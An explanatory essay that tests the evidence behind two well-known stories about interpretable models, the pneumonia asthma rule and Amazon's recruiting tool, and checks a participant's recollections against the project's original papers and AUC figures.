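# When reading a transparent model stopped or changed a deployment: the pneumonia asthma rule, Amazon's recruiting tool and similar cases

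## What it means to read a model, and how to judge a story about it

A machine-learning model is a formula or a set of rules that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones. Some models are simple enough that a person can read them and see what the computer picked up from the data. Two stories about people who did this come up often in discussions of artificial intelligence.

According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), researchers in the mid-1990s were training models to predict deaths from pneumonia when they found that one model, a readable set of rules, rated patients with asthma as low risk. They inferred that their more accurate neural network had learned the same thing, and perhaps other dangerous things that nobody could see, so they decided not to use it on patients.

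Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that by 2015 Amazon had realised its experimental tool for scoring résumés was not neutral between men and women. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon edited the tool and later disbanded the team that built it.

How well these stories are documented is a separate question from how common such cases are, since a story may be true in every detail and still describe a rare case.

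### What a reader sees

A transparent model is one whose rules, weights or curves a person can read directly. An opaque model, such as a neural network, also consists of numbers, but a reader cannot tell from them what the model has learned.

Take an invented clinic that wants to predict which patients will miss an appointment. A rule list for the job might run like this:

- If the patient missed the last two appointments, predict a miss.
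- Otherwise, if the patient is under 30 and booked more than 60 days ahead, predict a miss.
- Otherwise, predict that the patient will come.

The reader starts at the top, and the first rule that fits decides the case. Real rule lists can be just as short. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives one with three rules that uses age, sex and number of past offences to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years. On data from one Florida county, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that takes in more than 130 factors.

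A logistic regression replaces the rules with weights (also called coefficients). Each feature has one number, which raises or lowers the score, and the scores add up. They add up on the scale of log-odds, which takes a moment to get used to. If the probability of a miss is $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Suppose the clinic's baseline risk is 11%, and that the model gives a weight of −0.5 to patients who need an interpreter. Then:

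- The baseline odds are 0.11/0.89, or about 0.124.
- A weight of −0.5 multiplies the odds by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, which gives 0.075.
- Odds of 0.075 correspond to a probability of 0.075/1.075, or about 7.0%.

So the weight lowers the risk from 11% to 7%. The 11% baseline is realistic, since 10.86% of the patients in the pneumonia data died. The same weight would lower a 50% risk to about 38%, so a reader needs to know the patient's starting risk to convert a weight into percentage points.

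In the invented clinic, patients who need an interpreter miss fewer appointments because staff phone them the day before. The weight describes the past accurately, but if the clinic used the model to decide whom to phone, these patients would stop getting calls and more of them would miss appointments. This is confounding by treatment, in which a group looks low-risk in the data because it received better care. The asthma rule is another example. Someone who works at the front desk may notice the problem when reading the weight, though nothing in the data would show it.

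A generalized additive model, or GAM, swaps the single weight for a curve. In a logistic regression, each extra year of age moves the log-odds by the same amount. In a GAM the age curve can bend: +0.6 at age 20, say, −0.3 at 55 and +0.2 at 85, which would put a typical 20-year-old at about 18% and a typical 55-year-old at about 8%. The reader gets one such plot per feature, and the model is their sum:

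$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the baseline and each $f$ is a curve. A logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Two widely used versions, the GA2M and the explainable boosting machine, also allow terms for pairs of features, which a reader sees as heat maps.

Because the model adds its terms together, a person can flatten or redraw one curve without changing the others. Caruana and colleagues centre each curve on zero, so that deleting one does not shift the average prediction. They also note that if developers drop a feature and retrain, the other curves move, because correlated features account for part of the missing feature's effect. A feature that stands in for another is called a proxy, as attendance at a women's college is for sex. A deleted term's effect can return through its proxies, so removing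 an offending term may not solve the problem, even if developers declare it solved.

Readability is a matter of degree. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) notes that when a model combines many weighted rules, each rule is clear but the total is less so. *BAM* (2026) says that the free-form curves in GAMs can be hard to interpret on their own. A model with enough terms is also too large for anyone to read in full. Caruana and colleagues' GA2M for predicting hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms, and they presented it through three patients and the top six terms for each.

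Developers choosing between a readable model and an opaque one also compare their AUCs. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks cases. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one who missed an appointment and one who came, it is the probability that the model gave the higher risk to the one who missed. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* defines it this way. A model with an AUC of 0.86 therefore ranks about 86 in 100 such pairs correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, doubling every patient's predicted odds would leave it unchanged.

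### Reading, testing and explaining

Reading a model means looking at what it has learned. Testing it means running it on cases and looking at its output, and the two can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Developers usually test on past cases that they kept out of training. At the clinic, staff phoned the patients in those cases too, so the interpreter weight makes the predictions more accurate and probably raises the AUC, even though it is a fault.

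A test designed for the purpose can do much better. With a logistic regression, changing one feature and comparing the two log-odds recovers the weight exactly, without opening the model. Outsiders often have no option but to test outputs. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and found that large audits of outputs were highly effective. Their example is Gender Shades, an audit that measured how accuracy in commercial facial recognition differed by race and gender. Many organisations cited it when they later suspended sales or use, so decisions changed without anyone reading a model. A report that a tool "penalized" some word therefore doesn't show that anyone read the model, since a developer could have learned of the penalty from a list of weights or by running pairs of résumés through the tool.

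People also apply explanation tools to opaque models. Such a tool typically builds a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and the person reads the imitation. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere there would be no need for the original. Even when its outputs match, it can misdescribe how the original works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all, because its scores could track race through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. *ParamBoost* (2026) raises the narrower concern that local explanations of this kind are valid only at observed data points. These tools can still be useful for finding faults, but an episode in which one of them revealed the problem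 is not evidence about transparent models.

### What can happen to the model

"Stopped or changed" covers four outcomes. Developers may drop a model before anyone uses it, or edit it and go ahead. An organisation may withdraw a model already in use, or replace a model with another one before or after it goes into use. A single project can have several of these outcomes, as the pneumonia project did when it dropped the neural network and turned to a logistic regression. Johnson and colleagues found that many owners tried to repair an algorithm before abandoning it, so the fault that prompted the repair may not be what ended the project.

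These outcomes are not equally visible. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) compared abandoned systems in a public register of AI incidents with cases that practitioners described in a survey. Most of the systems in the register had reached deployment, while many of those in the survey had not. A model that someone reads, dislikes and quietly deletes will not appear in any register.

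### Five questions to ask of each story

1. Could someone read the model?
2. Did reading it reveal the fault?
3. Did a decision change?
4. Was the reading the reason for the change?
5. Who says so?

Whether a model can be read depends partly on who is trying to read it. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to follow from models that are only secret, and judges from COMPAS's documentation that it is secret. Its owner could read it, but a defendant could not. If nobody involved could read the model, the case may still be instructive, but it is relevant to a different argument.

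Even when a model is readable, a test, a complaint or a journalist may have revealed the fault, in which case reading the model can at most have confirmed it. A fault that everyone can see also may not change anything. In five of the cases in Chappidi and Singh's survey, practitioners thought their organisation should have abandoned the system, but the organisation carried on with it.

The weakest part of most stories is the claim that reading the model caused the decision to stop or change it. TechSpot reports that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers to find out why about 80% of AI projects fail. If that figure is anywhere near right, many projects will end after someone finds a fault in the model, even when the fault wasn't the reason. Dastin reports that Amazon's tool, for example, also recommended unqualified people and returned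 results "almost at random", which could have been reason enough to end the project.

The owner's stated reason can't simply be accepted either. Few owners in the cases that Johnson and colleagues collected gave one publicly, and the researchers suspect that shareholders or financial projections sometimes influenced decisions in ways no public source mentions. When Stanford took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for misinformation, a spokesperson cited the cost of keeping it online, according to Chappidi and Singh. Reasons also overlap, and the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey usually gave several.

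The useful test is to ask what would have happened if nobody had looked inside the model. Developers would probably have abandoned a failing model anyway. Giving up a model that was outperforming its rivals is much stronger evidence, because poor performance can't explain the decision. By this test, the pneumonia story starts out stronger than the Amazon one, if the account of it is accurate.

### Who says so

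Five kinds of source turn up, and in general they deserve trust in this order.

The best sources are papers, minutes or reports that people wrote during the project or when it reported its results, because the writers did not yet know which detail would become famous. But technical papers describe models at length and barely mention decisions, so if a paper doesn't mention a decision, that is weak evidence that nobody made it.

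An official inquiry comes next. It takes place after the event and may be looking for someone to blame, but it can often demand documents and question named witnesses. It also has to publish its reasoning, which others can then challenge.

A participant's recollection comes next. The participant was there, which counts for a lot, but memory is worse than most people suppose. In *If My Memory Serves Me Well*, the psychologist Storms (2024) tested his own memory using 2,691 diary notes that he had made over 24 years and never reread. He remembered fewer than two thirds of the events, dated 2% of them correctly and was off by about a year and a half on average. In *Fade In, Fade Out*, people described the same real events on two occasions, and only 43% of the details in the second account matched the first. People rarely contradicted themselves outright, but mostly left things out and added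 new ones, which is a good reason to be wary of a vivid detail that first appears years later. These were ordinary personal memories, and a scientist writing with co-authors and old papers to hand should do better. Storms also remembered best the events he had gone over often, which is mildly encouraging for a story that its teller has told many times.

A press report from unnamed sources ranks lower because the reader cannot judge how reliable they are. Dastin cited five people familiar with Amazon's project, but the reader cannot know which of them saw the models and which heard about them from colleagues. A press report can still rank higher if the other account was written much later. An engineer who talks to a reporter a year after the event may give a better account than the same engineer would write twenty years after it.

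Hearsay ranks last as evidence, however often people repeat it. The standard cautionary tale is that the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but it learned only to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, in which the network variously picked up on the weather, the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory had developed the film. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, told the film version as fact in 2011. The essay reports that years of searching turned up no primary source. It concludes that the incident probably never happened and that the story may have grown out of a speculative question at a conference in the 1960s.

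Each of the five questions needs its own grade, because a source can be good on one question and poor on another. A developer may remember exactly what the weight was but only be able to guess why the executives cancelled the project.

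## The pneumonia asthma rule as a participant tells it

The story of the asthma rule comes from Rich Caruana, who trained the neural network as a graduate student and later joined Microsoft Research. He tells it in a 2015 paper with five co-authors, but only he also worked on the project's main report from the time, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). The 2015 account of the 1990s is in effect one participant's recollection after about twenty years.

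### From the rule to the decision

The researchers wanted to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home with antibiotics. Fewer admissions would save money. Caruana and colleagues also point out that hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems, so a low-risk patient may be safer outside one. The researchers hoped to try a model in a clinical trial, and the neural network was a strong candidate because it was their most accurate model.

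A friend of Caruana's at another university was training rule-based models on the same data. *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) identifies him as Richard Ambrosino. One night his software produced a rule that Caruana and colleagues write as HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that a pneumonia patient with a history of asthma is less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. In Christian's stronger version, the rule also recommends outpatient treatment for such a patient. The difference matters because a prediction endangers patients only if someone uses it to decide who goes home.

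Ambrosino and Caruana took the rule to the next project meeting. The doctors there considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients, but they thought the pattern could be real, because asthmatic patients get fast and aggressive treatment. Caruana concluded that his network had learned the pattern too. The team went ahead with logistic regression instead of the network.

Caruana told the story again in a conference abstract of February 2017, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017), in the slides for a talk that August, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017), and in a podcast interview with Microsoft Research (2018). The sequence of events stays the same, but some details shift:

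| Account | Why asthmatic patients did well | Had the network learned the rule? | Who decided against the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues, 2015 | They usually went straight to intensive care | "Certainly" | Not stated |
| Caruana, February 2017 | They probably went straight to hospital, possibly to intensive care, and sought help sooner | "Pretty sure" | "We" |
| Caruana, August 2017 | They got aggressive treatment, often in intensive care, and often sought help sooner | "Probably" | "We" |
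| Microsoft Research, 2018 | They got an earlier diagnosis and aggressive treatment | "Probably" | Caruana advised against using it |

In these accounts, only Caruana explains the decision. A senior doctor on the project, or whoever would have run the trial, might have given a different reason.

### One model read, another dropped

The team found the worrying rule in a different model, and nobody read the neural network itself. They reasoned that the rule reflected a pattern in the data, and that an accurate model trained on that data would have learned the same pattern. This inference was sensible, and the logistic regression supported it because it had also learned that asthma lowered risk. The researchers could also have tested the network directly by giving it the same patients with asthma switched on and then off, but Caruana describes no such test.

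The team therefore went ahead with a model that had learned the same asthma pattern that caused the alarm. Caruana and colleagues explain that this fault was easy to correct, because someone could change the asthma weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

Caruana and his colleagues thought the network could also have been repaired, and they list several ways to do it, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients or removing the asthma feature. But they worried that it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for. In their hypothetical example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. Caruana told Microsoft Research that he could probably have fixed the asthma problem, but he was scared of anything similar that the network had learned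 and the rule learner had missed.

Caruana may have been too optimistic about the repair. The 2015 paper gives removing the asthma feature as one of the repairs, but in the February 2017 abstract he writes that removing the variables for asthma, chest pain and heart disease cannot solve the problem. The later view is easier to defend because the data also record wheezing and chronic lung disease, which a network without the asthma feature could use as proxies for asthma.

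It is hard to say what would have happened if Ambrosino had never noticed the rule. Caruana might have objected anyway, since he says in the same abstract that the team knew using a black box for such predictions was risky. The rule at least gave him a concrete example to show the doctors.

### A true pattern that gives bad advice

The asthma rule can be correct about the past and still kill people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 100 have asthma:

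| Patients | Care | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | Intensive care | 6 | 6% |
| 900 without asthma | Ordinary ward | 99 | 11% |
| All 1,000 | As above | 105 | 10.5% |
| The same 100 with asthma, if sent home | None in hospital | 20 | 20% |

The last row never happened, so it isn't in the records. In a logistic regression trained on the other rows, the weight on asthma is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the odds of death with and without asthma. Those odds are 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064, with asthma and 0.11/0.89, or about 0.124, without it. The ratio is about 0.52, which gives a weight of about −0.66. The invented gap is close to the one Caruana remembers. He told Microsoft Research that asthmatic patients had "almost half the chance of dying".

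Now the hospital starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. The asthmatic patients, at 6%, lose their intensive care, and 20 of them die instead of 6. Testing the model beforehand on past cases would have given no warning, because about 6% of the asthmatic patients in those cases died, just as the model predicted. More records of the same kind wouldn't have helped either. Even if 10% of the asthmatic patients in the records had gone home, their average death rate would have been

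$$0.9 \times 6\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 7.4\%,$$

which is still below the cut-off.

Caruana gave a simpler example in a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal. If a hospital gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with a certain heart disease, its records contain no such patients who went without it, so no model can learn the aspirin's effect from those records.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, describe the pneumonia problem as applying a model to the wrong question. The pneumonia researchers had data on how likely patients were to survive with the usual inpatient care, but they wanted to know how likely patients were to survive at home, which is a causal question about the effect of changing care. Lasko and colleagues accept that a readable model was valuable because it exposed the problem. But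 they object to patching the model by changing the asthma weight, because it would still predict survival with inpatient care.

In the invented hospital, the objection affects who is admitted. With the asthma weight set to zero, a typical asthmatic patient has a predicted risk of 11% and is admitted, but a healthier one with a predicted risk of 5% is sent home. For the model to predict the typical patient's true risk at home, which is 20%, the weight would have to be about +0.70. That would raise the healthier patient's predicted risk to 9.6%, enough for admission. The records give no basis for +0.70, so a doctor would have to supply it. The other weights were also learned from patients who received hospital care, so any of them could mislead in the same way.

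The original weight is right for an insurer. Caruana imagines a company estimating how much money to set aside for the future care of patients who survive. In the example, 94 of the 100 asthmatic patients survive under current practice, but a company that changed the weight to zero would budget for only 89. The insurer can use the prediction because budgeting doesn't change how patients are treated. If the company took the low death rate as a reason to stop paying for intensive care, it would make the same mistake as the hospital.

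### Did the doctors have the right explanation?

The 2015 paper presents the intensive-care explanation as fact. In the February 2017 abstract, Caruana reports that the doctors said asthmatic patients "probably" went straight to hospital, and Christian quotes him saying much the same. The hedged version is more believable as a record of the meeting, because the doctors were trying to make sense of a surprising rule. The models couldn't have settled the matter, because the 46 features Caruana and colleagues list for each patient include admission through the emergency room but not intensive care or how long the patient had been ill.

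Researchers have since found similar patterns in other infections. Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues studied 1,520 patients in 75 UK hospitals during the 2009 influenza pandemic for *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (2013). Of those with asthma, 11.2% died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the others. In the Spanish COVID-19 studies pooled in *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, hospitalised patients with asthma had 27% lower odds of death than those without.

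The evidence on pneumonia itself supports the rule less. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) reports that asthmatic patients were younger than other pneumonia patients and had similar outcomes. Age alone could produce a rule like Ambrosino's, because younger patients are less likely to die. But age probably doesn't explain the whole pattern in the 1990s data, because the logistic regression adjusted for age and still associated asthma with lower risk.

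*Additive effects of coexisting respiratory comorbidities on overall or respiratory mortality* reports that people with both asthma and pneumonia died at 1.56 times the rate of a control group. This doesn't contradict the rule, because the controls were people without asthma in general, while the rule compares pneumonia patients with and without asthma.

Intensive care is a doubtful explanation for the pattern. In *Outcomes and risk factors with COVID-19 or influenza in hospitalized asthma patients*, those with asthma went to intensive care more often than other patients and died less often, as the doctors would have expected. But Myles and colleagues counted intensive care as a bad outcome and still found fewer bad outcomes among patients with asthma, so extra intensive care is unlikely to explain their result. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*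 covers people with severe sepsis who were all in intensive care, so access to it can't explain why 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma.

The other part of the explanation is that asthmatic patients get help sooner. Infection Control Today reported that earlier help seemed to make a difference in the UK influenza data. But in *Asthma in older people hospitalized with influenza in Spain*, patients with asthma had been ill longer before admission and were still less likely to die.

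Steroids may matter too. In *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*, a US study, 61% of patients with asthma received oral or intravenous steroids, compared with 29% of the others, but the groups did not differ significantly in how soon they got antiviral drugs. According to Infection Control Today, the UK asthmatic patients who did better had also been using inhaled steroids regularly before they reached hospital. If inhaled steroids partly explain the better outcomes, patients would keep some of their protection when a doctor sent them home.

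Doctors may also admit asthmatic patients whose pneumonia is mild enough that they would send them home if they didn't have asthma. Admitted patients with asthma would then die less often than other admitted patients, even if the extra care did nothing for them. The rule would still be misleading, because the lower death rate would be due to milder pneumonia rather than asthma, but sending these patients home would cause fewer deaths than in the worked example.

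The doctors were probably right that the pattern was real and that care contributed to it. Their more specific explanation, intensive care, is much less certain. The claim that sending asthmatic patients home would be dangerous rests on medical judgement because collecting the data to measure the danger would be unethical, as Caruana notes in the August 2017 slides.

### How far back the written record goes

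The 2015 paper is the earliest written mention of the asthma rule found so far. According to Lasko and colleagues, however, the researchers had already stated in their 1997 report that they were assuming patients with a low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthma, but Lasko and colleagues credit the 2015 paper with identifying that case.

*The use of physician domain knowledge to improve the learning* (Ambrosino and Buchanan, 1999) is a promising place to look for a mention of the rule from the 1990s. Ambrosino found the rule, Bruce Buchanan also worked on the pneumonia project, and the paper is about how doctors' knowledge can improve rules that a computer has learned. Caruana's 1999 paper on case-based explanation is another candidate. A passage about asthma in either paper would be much stronger evidence for the rule's discovery. To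 be strong evidence for the decision too, it would also have to explain why the team dropped the network.

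## What the pneumonia project's own papers record

The pneumonia researchers published detailed papers on their data and models in 1995, 1997 and 2005. None of the three mentions the asthma rule or a decision against the neural network. But they contain enough numbers to check other parts of Caruana's account, including how much accuracy the team would have given up and which logistic regression model doctors ended up using.

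### The rule learner in 1995

Caruana and colleagues cite a 1995 conference paper by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues as the source for the rule learner. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* describes one program that searches past cases for plausible rules and a second that then keeps the subset that makes the least serious mistakes.

Sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than admitting one who would have been fine, so the weight given to each mistake matters. When the researchers treated the two mistakes as equally bad, the software rated 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 422 of those patients had died. When they treated the first mistake as 30 times as bad as the second, it rated 1,521 patients as low risk, of whom 15 had died. That death rate of about 1% is roughly what the project's doctors wanted.

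Asthma was one of 47 attributes that the software could use, but neither of the two rules printed in the paper includes it. One predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, and the other predicts high risk for patients whose systolic blood pressure is below 60.

Rules of this kind put a patient in a class without comparing the patient with others, so Caruana's formula, in which asthma implies "LowerRisk", is probably a paraphrase of a rule like "if the patient has asthma, predict low risk". Such a rule is a little less alarming at first sight. About 89% of all the patients survived, so predicting survival for asthmatic patients would usually be right even if asthma made no difference. To see that the data linked asthma with lower risk, someone would have had to look at the rule's strength as well as its wording.

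Ambrosino and colleagues also warn that their data cover only hospital patients. They first called the two classes "outpatient therapy" and "admit", but switched to "low risk" and "high risk" because they couldn't tell from the data what would happen to anyone at home. They write that any model trained on these data relies on the assumption that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would not have a higher one as outpatients. They planned to check this with a second dataset that included outpatients.

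So by 1995 the team knew about the general problem that the asthma rule illustrates. If Ambrosino did find the rule, it showed them a particular group of patients for whom the assumption fails.

In the same paper, Ambrosino and colleagues give another reason for preferring simple models. They say the ideal model would need only a few findings, and a doctor could do the calculation on paper. A neural network doesn't meet that requirement, even if it has learned nothing dangerous.

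### Eight models with similar error rates

Cooper and colleagues published the main comparison in 1997, with Caruana and Ambrosino as co-authors. They trained eight models, including a logistic regression, the rule learner and a neural network, on data from 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The patients came from 78 American hospitals.

The researchers compared eight models by the death rate among the patients each model picked out as likely survivors. The report contains no AUCs. When each model picked out 30% of the test patients, or about 1,306 people, fewer than 1.5% of them died, which is fewer than 20 people. The researchers repeated the comparison for groups of between 10% and 60% of the patients, and the models' death rates were always within one percentage point of each other.

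One percentage point isn't trivial when the error rate is only about 1%, but the test set was too small to establish that most of these differences were real. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a study would need between about 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show a difference between logistic regression and any one of the other models. At each group size, the neural network, the logistic regression or a third model that blended several regressions had the lowest error rate.

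In the 1997 results, the neural network was among the best models but had no clear lead over logistic regression, so the project would have lost little by choosing the regression. This weakens the part of the story in which the team gave up a model that clearly outperformed its rivals.

The project's papers better support other parts of Caruana's account, including his description of opacity as a concern in the 1990s. Cooper and colleagues, whose network had about 600 weights, write that it is difficult "to inspect a trained network to see what it has learned", and also difficult to add medical knowledge that the data lack.

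The rules were easier to read than the network, but four runs of the rule learner produced 738 of them. A typical rule had two or three conditions. The final models used between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 204. These models used an average of 41 of the 46 available variables, so asthma very probably appears somewhere in the rules, but Cooper and colleagues print no rule that mentions it.

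When rules disagreed about whether a patient would live or die, the software added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the prediction with the larger total. An asthma rule could therefore be outweighed for a particular patient, and deleting it would leave the prediction to the other rules. Working out how many patients the asthma rule would send home would take much longer than the few seconds needed to read it.

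The report also contains evidence relevant to Caruana's inference that the network must have learned whatever the rule learner had. Cooper and colleagues compared which deaths five of the models, including the network but not the rule learner, had failed to predict. When each model selected 30% of the patients as likely survivors, 31 patients who died were in at least one model's group. Twelve of those 31 were in only one group, and one was in all five.

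So models with very similar error rates made quite different mistakes. This is a reason to prefer Caruana's later "probably" to the "certainly" of 2015. It doesn't refute him, because models can agree about a broad pattern such as asthma and still disagree about borderline patients. It also gives some support to his other worry, that the network could have had faults that no other model would reveal.

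### Where 0.86 and 0.77 come from

The network's advantage looks large in the 2015 account, where Caruana and colleagues write that it had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures almost certainly come from a later study of different patients.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) compared 11 models on 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia. The Pneumonia Patient Outcomes Research Team (PORT) had enrolled these patients, some of them outpatients, between 1991 and 1994. The models predicted any "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for a reason such as respiratory failure. Of the 79 test patients who had a dire outcome, 45 were still alive after 30 days.

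The AUCs for five of the models were:

| Model | Trained on 800 patients | Trained on all 1,601 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with Caruana's newer training methods | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.834 | 0.854 |
| Simple Bayes | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Rule learner | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

The top and bottom figures in the last column round to 0.86 and 0.77. The study came out about a decade after the events in the story, but it could still be the source. The researchers ran the regressions on Windows NT 4.0, an operating system from 1996, so they may have had some of the results long before they published them.

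Oddly, the logistic regression did much worse with the most training data, scoring 0.774 after scoring 0.829 with 800 patients and 0.828 with 1,200. Cooper and colleagues suggest that their method of selecting variables could be responsible. They had also changed some of the software's settings between runs. The network's lead is about 0.03 over the regression's best score, instead of 0.09.

Other readable models besides logistic regression were also nearly as accurate as the network. The rule learner scored 0.851 with only 35 rules. Given 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one patient who had a dire outcome and one who did not, the network would rank about 12 more pairs correctly than the rules would, and the difference was not statistically significant. Simple Bayes, which treats each finding as a separate piece of evidence, scored 0.854, and Caruana and colleagues list it among the more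 intelligible methods.

The asthma rule probably didn't come from this dataset. Cooper and colleagues' 2005 paper lists the variables that each model used. Asthma was available, but neither the 35 rules nor the logistic regression's 102 variables include it. Caruana and colleagues say that their logistic regression had learned that asthma lowers risk, so they must mean a different regression. The asthma rule and the wide accuracy gap appear close together in the 2015 paper, so a reader could easily assume they describe the same models.

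On the larger dataset, which is the more likely home of the rule, the 2015 paper puts the network only about 0.02 ahead of logistic regression. It refers readers to a table for this, but the table has no row for the network. The figures it does give come from new models that Caruana and colleagues trained on the 1990s patients, using the original split between training and test cases:

- Logistic regression scored 0.843.
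- A random forest, which is an opaque model made up of many decision trees, scored 0.846.
- The GA2M scored 0.858.

If the network really was 0.02 ahead of the regression, the GA2M had closed most of the gap by 2015 while remaining readable. The GA2M also associated asthma with a lower risk of death, which is good evidence that the pattern is in the data, whoever first noticed it.

### The team recommended studying a network in 2005

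The 2005 paper is harder to fit with the story than the other two. Its best model was a neural network, which the paper presents as potentially able to improve care and save a great deal of money.

They calculated the savings by assuming that doctors would follow the model's predictions. In the test set of 686 patients, doctors had admitted 406. Following the network would have meant admitting 292, a reduction of 16.6% of all the patients. About 1,256,000 people a year went to American emergency departments with pneumonia, and treating one in hospital cost about $7,096 more than treating one at home. The estimated saving was therefore

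$$1{,}256{,}000 \times 0.166 \times \$7{,}096 \approx \$1.479 \text{ billion}$$

a year, in 1994 dollars.

The predictions also looked safe. Five (1.3%) of the 394 patients the network would have sent home had a dire outcome, compared with five (1.8%) of the 280 patients doctors actually sent home.

But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital. To count them as safe at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that they would have done just as well without hospital care. They state this assumption openly and defend it on the grounds that these patients were at very low risk. The asthma rule is supposed to have exposed this same assumption, so the paper would have been an obvious place to mention the rule. Cooper and colleagues say nothing about asthma, although it was one of the network's 196 inputs.

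The paper treats a network as a promising candidate for medical use, and the two main people in the story both contributed to it. Caruana is a co-author, and the network used training methods he had helped to develop. The paper thanks Ambrosino for help with the data.

This could be consistent with the decision Caruana describes. Cooper and colleagues call their results preliminary and ask for carefully designed studies before anyone relies on those results. A team could reasonably refuse to try a network on patients in the 1990s and still think a better one deserved study ten years later.

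The newer network may also have been less exposed to the asthma problem. Some of its training patients had been treated at home, and an admission to intensive care for respiratory failure now counted as a bad outcome. If an asthmatic patient survived only because of intensive care, the data would often record a dire outcome instead of a success. Changing the outcome this way wouldn't help with patients who did well because they got antibiotics early or went to intensive care as a precaution. Cooper and colleagues give a general reason for the change, that doctors worry about more than death when they decide whom to admit.

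Still, nothing in the 2005 paper suggests that the project had once rejected neural networks as too dangerous. Cooper and colleagues conclude that it is important to seek models with the best possible predictive performance. In 2015 Caruana and his new co-authors argued that a less accurate model can be the right choice if people can read it.

### Which logistic regression did doctors use?

Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that "logistic regression was used instead" of the network. A page later they wrote, more cautiously, that the team decided to go forward only with intelligible models such as logistic regression. None of the three project papers describes using a logistic regression from the machine-learning comparison on patients.

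The logistic regression that the project went forward with may be a small model in the 1997 report. The researchers chose nine variables with a separate method, then fitted a logistic regression with ten parameters. Cooper and colleagues had made preliminary paper versions of this model and several others and planned to test their accuracy, which counts as going forward with logistic regression. Their stated reason was that doctors could use small models more quickly and without a computer.

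The Pneumonia Severity Index is a better candidate for a model that doctors actually used. Michael Fine, the pneumonia specialist who co-wrote all three project papers, also led the work on the index. He and his colleagues introduced it in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997). They derived it from 14,199 inpatients, the same number as in the machine-learning comparison, and then checked it on 38,039 other inpatients and on the 2,287 PORT patients. The index is based on a logistic regression, according to the 2005 paper.

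The index is very easy to read. A patient gets one point per year of age, minus ten for women, plus points for certain findings. *The pneumonia severity index* (Wang, Willis and Yih, 2021) lists most of these findings, including cancer (30 points), liver disease (20), heart failure (10) and acidic blood (30). The table in the MSD Manual's *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* recommends treatment at home for scores up to 90 and admission above that. A 70-year-old man with heart failure scores 80 and can usually go home. If his blood is also acidic, he scores 110 and the hospital should admit him.

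Asthma isn't on the list, so the same man with asthma still scores 80. The list also omits chronic lung disease and chest pain, the other two conditions that Caruana and colleagues found suspicious when they read their GA2M in 2015.

There is no evidence that anyone read the regression and took these terms out. The builders of the logistic regression in the 1997 comparison dropped any variable that failed a test of statistical significance, and Fine's group may have dropped asthma from the index in the same way. A weight of zero doesn't fully solve the problem, because it doesn't raise the score of an asthmatic patient who would be in danger at home. The MSD Manual's advice allows a doctor to override the score, since many clinicians admit anyone with low blood oxygen whatever their score.

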